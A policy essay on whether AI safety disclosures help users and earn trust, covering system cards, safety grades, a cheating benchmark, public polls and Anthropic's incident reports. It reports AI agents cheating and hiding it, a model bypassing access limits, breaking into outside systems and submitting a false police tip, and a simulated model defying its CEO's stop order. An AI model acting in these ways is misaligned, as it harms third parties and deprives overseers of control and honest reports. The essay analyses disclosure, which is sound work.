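The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that laws requiring disclosure can help consumers much. They argue that people face far more disclosures than they can read, don't understand the complicated ones, and often don't want to make the decision themselves. As Ho and colleagues note, Ben-Shahar and Schneider called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", though they once described the Los Angeles grades as an effective "emblem of simplification". By 2014 they also doubted the illness figure.

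This argument is convincing for ordinary chatbot users, few of whom will read a 300-page card. It is weaker for a business that can pay someone to read the card before signing a large contract. Disclosure is also harder to simplify for AI than for restaurants. A restaurant inspector checks for one kind of harm, and a dirty kitchen is bad for every customer. A single grade for a chatbot would have to combine privacy, accuracy, resistance to attack and help with weapons, and a student and a bank would weigh these very differently.

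### Who does the reading and testing?

Long documents can still help people who never open them if someone else turns them into something usable. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that detailed restaurant inspection records let intermediaries examine how well a food safety programme works and explain it to consumers more persuasively.

Some intermediaries summarize what developers disclose. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, and four days later Mowshowitz (2026) went through it section by section in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He concentrates on what is new and important and tries to skip unsurprising results. This saves his readers a lot of time, but a buyer may need a routine figure that he leaves out.

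Others grade the companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a survey that the companies could choose to answer. Two of the six areas are particularly relevant to users:

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
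| OpenAI | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The overall grade can mislead someone with a particular concern. Meta came fourth overall, but the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than it on current harms. The overall grade also includes "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company scored above D+ in that category, which is a good reason to worry about the industry but gives users little help in choosing a chatbot.

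Companies that publish more give the reviewers more evidence to credit, and ten of the 37 indicators cover information sharing. The Future of Life Institute openly aims to put pressure on companies' reputations. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, compares individual models. Gray Swan runs its own tests instead of relying on developers' cards. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company holds public contests with prizes to collect realistic attacks. In the November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get 26 models to misbehave, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded.

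One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting this. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Models from the same company can also differ widely, which a single grade for the company would not show. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

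Small differences between scores are much less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on which risk is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on prompt injection, so a buyer who looked only at cheating might reject a model that suits them better.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. This doesn't show that OpenAI's first place is undeserved, though a second tester should repeat the comparison.

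Non-profit testers can also have financial ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 38% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, though none came from the companies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Users therefore need intermediaries to disclose their methods and funding, much as they need developers to disclose their tests.

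### A hospital chooses between two models

Suppose a hospital is choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a hospital stay. The model would read the patient's records and letters from outside clinics, and a hospital doctor would check each draft. The hospital needs to know five things to choose between them.

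| Question | What current system cards offer | Where to find the rest |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model invent or leave out something important? | Accuracy on general or standard test questions | A trial on the hospital's old records |
| Does it make more mistakes with some patients, such as those with rare diseases? | At best, general tests for bias | The same trial, with separate results for each group |
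| Could instructions hidden in a letter mislead it? | Often, how many attacks succeeded in the developer's tests | Independent comparisons; a test of the finished product |
| Who can see, store or train on patients' data? | Usually a general account of training data, not the terms for this customer | The contract and privacy terms |
| Which version will the hospital get, and will it hear about changes? | The version, and sometimes a log of changes to the card | The contract |

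Cards help most with hidden instructions and versions, and least with patients' data and mistakes in the summaries, the two issues that will probably decide the purchase. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log and long sections on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Those long sections matter for deciding whether anyone should release such a model, but they contain little about how well it summarizes a patient's stay.

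The tracker helps a little more. Astra's much lower cheating rate would matter if the hospital planned to let the model work through records unsupervised overnight. But because a doctor checks every draft and letters arrive from outside, resistance to hidden instructions may matter more, so the hospital should compare the two models' scores on that benchmark. It can ignore the figures on chemical weapons, where Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts and Neon's in 5.7%.

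Only a trial can show which model makes fewer mistakes, and it has to be fairly large. If one model makes a serious mistake in 2% of summaries and the other in 4%, the worse model would give doctors four more serious mistakes to catch each day at 200 summaries a day. Yet a trial with 300 summaries from each model would miss that difference about 70% of the time, by the usual standard of statistical significance. A trial with 1,500 from each would miss it only about 10% of the time. Doctors would need 500 hours to mark all 3,000 summaries at ten minutes each, so hospitals would do better to divide the work and share the results.

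## Does disclosure earn public trust?

A hospital that has tested a model on its own records has little need to rely on the developer's claims. Most people cannot run such a test, so they have to decide whether to believe the developer. The UK government expects disclosure to make them more willing to believe it, which would be good only if the developer is trustworthy.

### Trust and trustworthiness

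Trust is an attitude people have towards a company, while trustworthiness is a quality of the company itself, and either can exist without the other. In O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who cheated hundreds of investors out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. His investors trusted him too much, and more trust would have made their losses worse. O'Neill therefore thinks it foolish to aim simply for more trust, and argues instead for "well placed trust and well placed mistrust".

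To place trust well, people have to judge whether an institution is honest in its claims and commitments, competent at the task, and reliable in both. These judgments can differ by task, so someone might reasonably trust a developer to keep a conversation private but not to contain an experimental model.

O'Neill argues that transparency is not enough for such judgements, because it only puts content in the public domain. It gives institutions some incentive to behave well, but people with little time or knowledge often cannot find the content, understand it or assess it. Long system cards have the same drawback. She had gone further in *Trust and Transparency*, the fourth of her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, arguing that openness can also provide more ways to deceive the public. A reassuring summary at the front of a very long card could mislead the public even if every sentence in the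 card is true.

Her alternative is "actual communication", supported by a good institutional culture. To communicate, a company has to find out whether its audience has understood, which it doesn't have to do when it publishes a document. Culture is a less useful guide for outsiders, because they can see a developer's culture even less clearly than its test results.

Polls of general trust can miss an improvement in people's judgement about which companies deserve trust. Suppose half the public trusts each of two developers, one careful and one careless. After both publish honest accounts of their safety work, 70% trust the careful company and 30% trust the careless one. The average is still 50%, so a poll about "AI companies" would show no change, even though people had become much better at telling the two apart. If trust in both companies had risen to 70%, the poll would have shown higher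 trust, but the careless company would not have deserved its gain.

### What surveys show

Recent surveys find little trust in the companies. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 59% of 5,410 American adults and 55% of 1,013 AI experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The experts were nearly as doubtful as the public, so ignorance of the technology probably does not explain much of the distrust.

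The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes an August poll by CNBC and Generation Lab of Americans aged 18 to 34. About three in four did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's experts had given Anthropic the best grade of nine companies for sharing information. Anthropic's record on sharing information had evidently not led young people to trust Amodei more than his rivals, though many may have known little about him or the grade.

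In September, nearly three in four respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). This complaint is slightly different from disbelieving what companies disclose, because a person can believe everything a company says about its precautions and still think them too weak.

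*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five people in Britain disliked the big AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* adds that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. Those industries publish health warnings and odds, which may help customers without making the companies more popular.

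Pollsters ask about AI more often than about its makers, and opinions of one can't stand in for opinions of the other. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports that people trust the makers even less than the technology. The wording of questions also affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer if they can. In Pew's latest survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones.

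Pew has asked that question for several years, which makes it possible to follow the trend:

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September. Since then, eleven other companies have published frameworks and system cards have grown to hundreds of pages, but concern has barely changed.

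Disclosure may still affect public concern. Concern might have risen further without it, given the news about job losses and escaped AI agents, or disclosure might have increased concern while useful new products reduced it. Disclosure also did not increase steadily over the period, since companies' average score on the main transparency index fell in 2025.

It is also somewhat unclear what these polls measure. O'Neill pointed out in her lectures that people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill* quotes her suggestion that the supposed crisis of trust may be mostly "a matter of what we tell inquisitive pollsters". Many people who distrust AI companies presumably still use chatbots, but asking a chatbot for a recipe requires very little trust in its maker and is no evidence of whether the user trusts that company to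 prevent a catastrophe.

### What experiments add

An experiment can isolate the effect of information by giving similar people different amounts of it. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course who marked one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for bias. One group saw only their final grade, a second also saw an explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw all of this plus the original marks and details of the calculation.

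Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally, whatever information they were shown. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less, unless they had read the explanation. When these students also received the additional detail given to the third group, their trust fell again. The study is too small to show how much detail is too much, because each group had about 34 students and only some of them were disappointed. It does suggest that information matters most to people who have just had bad news, and that a clear explanation can help them more than the raw data.

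*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, measured something closer to well-placed trust. In its experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the prediction. Those who saw the calculation did not follow the model more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A developer that measured only whether people felt well informed would have missed this harm.

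Neither experiment used a safety framework or a system card, and judging a grade or a price is much easier than judging whether a company can contain a dangerous model. A more relevant trial would give people documents from developers with good safety records and developers with bad ones, then measure whether reading them widened the gap in trust between the two groups of developers. Average trust would be the wrong outcome to measure, for the same reason that the polls are the wrong measure.

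In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for a task. This finding is little help in predicting how the public will react when a developer describes its model's faults. A student who admits that a chatbot helped with an essay may look lazy, but the developer is not admitting to a shortcut of that kind.

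### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by its own models during tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Most of these cases were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

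One form was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about homicides from the public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reached the site while assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model's tip, which said "I may have information regarding this case" and added that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The model left the name and contact fields blank. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

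The dates of the company's response come from Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Landymore dates the notice to police a day later than CBS News and Fortune do.

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
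| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. They said their own safeguards had limited its impact but did not make it less serious that an AI system had presented invented information as coming from someone who knew about a killing. They wanted Anthropic to make sure its tests could not affect the city's systems without the city's knowledge. Police officials later met the company's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

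Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report and gave less detail about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves, so in this case the public also heard from the people affected. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", which fairly describes a tip that went into a spam folder. But the police, who have to deal with grieving families and sort real leads from false ones, could better explain why it mattered.

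Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) adds that the company was improving its monitoring and planned to report on its models' behaviour more often. Cutting off web access is the easiest of these changes for an outside reviewer to verify, and it would have stopped the Philadelphia tip however badly the model behaved. But it does not protect websites when Anthropic's staff or customers give Claude internet access for ordinary work.

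### Early news and late news

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so the delay was mostly a failure of detection. O'Neill's three standards are honesty, competence and reliability. The report is some evidence of honesty, since the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. The 72 days are evidence of poor competence at monitoring. One report cannot establish reliability, which depends on whether Anthropic also publishes the next piece of bad news, especially if it is worse.

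In an experiment published in 2005 as *Stealing thunder*, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people rated an organisation as more credible when it revealed a crisis itself than when someone else did. Higher credibility in turn predicted that people would see the crisis as less severe. This gives companies a good reason to disclose incidents themselves, but it should worry the public a little, because who reveals an incident has no bearing on how much harm it did.

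When a company discloses an incident late, people want to know why it did not tell them sooner, as well as what happened. They often cannot tell whether it hid the incident or failed to notice it, unless it publishes the date of discovery as well as the date of the event. Anyone affected also has less time to protect themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that when Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, two of the victims did not know until Anthropic told them.

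Quick disclosures can be incomplete, however, as the same break-ins show. Anthropic announced three of them on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent missed a set from tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January.

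Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. In September the company reported that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe, so they do not contradict that report, but anyone who had taken it as a complete list of incidents would have felt misled a month later.

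Waiting for the full search would have left the public uninformed for another six weeks. A better course is to tell the people affected at once, publish what is known soon afterwards, and say plainly which records nobody has searched yet. Readers are then less likely to take a later correction as proof that the company lied.

### Is bad news good advertising?

Some critics suspect that AI companies publish alarming results to make their products sound powerful. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Anthropic seemed about to launch a model that had failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm and carried on even after a simulated Amodei looked at the evidence and told it to stop. The Bureau noted that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, which raises questions about the company's incentives and what the results can prove. The lead researcher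 replied that the findings still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

Both points have some merit. A model that defies its maker's chief executive for the sake of safety is alarming, but it also sounds clever and principled, and a reader could end up admiring the product. The test can still reveal a real problem, because a company that cannot stop its model from disobeying for good reasons may also be unable to stop it when its reasons are bad.

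The suspicion is much less plausible for the Philadelphia tip. The news that Haiku invented a murder witness won't attract customers, and the ten weeks Anthropic took to notice make the company look bad. Readers can look for this kind of harm to the developer when they judge a disclosure. A story about a model's frightening abilities does a developer little harm and may attract customers and investors. If a developer admits that its monitoring failed and gives dates, regulators and competitors can use the admission against it. California is already using some of OpenAI's admissions against the company in court.

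A related objection is that frequent reports make people used to danger. Anthropic published accounts of its models' misbehaviour in July, September and October, and OpenAI disclosed six cases in September. Anthropic's October report described the new cases as "significantly less severe" than its earlier break-ins. This was accurate, but a company with a bad enough past incident could say the same of almost any later one. Developers could avoid this problem by grading every incident on a fixed scale and publishing the number at each grade, along with the number of runs they searched. Readers could then see whether serious incidents were becoming more common, which separate reports don't show.

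The usual reply to both objections is that punishing developers for disclosing problems encourages them to disclose less. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year, and one publishes all ten while the other publishes two. If journalists and customers compare only the number of published incidents, the more open company looks five times as dangerous. Its executives may respond by searching fewer transcripts for incidents the following year.

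This is a good reason to treat concealment more harshly than disclosure, but disclosing an incident does not excuse the company from blame for it. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic both for what its model did and for how long the company took to report it. Their complaint would have been much stronger if they had found the tip themselves. The comparison between open and secretive companies would also be fairer if both had to report. The tip almost certainly fell outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so a competitor whose model had done the same thing could legally have said nothing.
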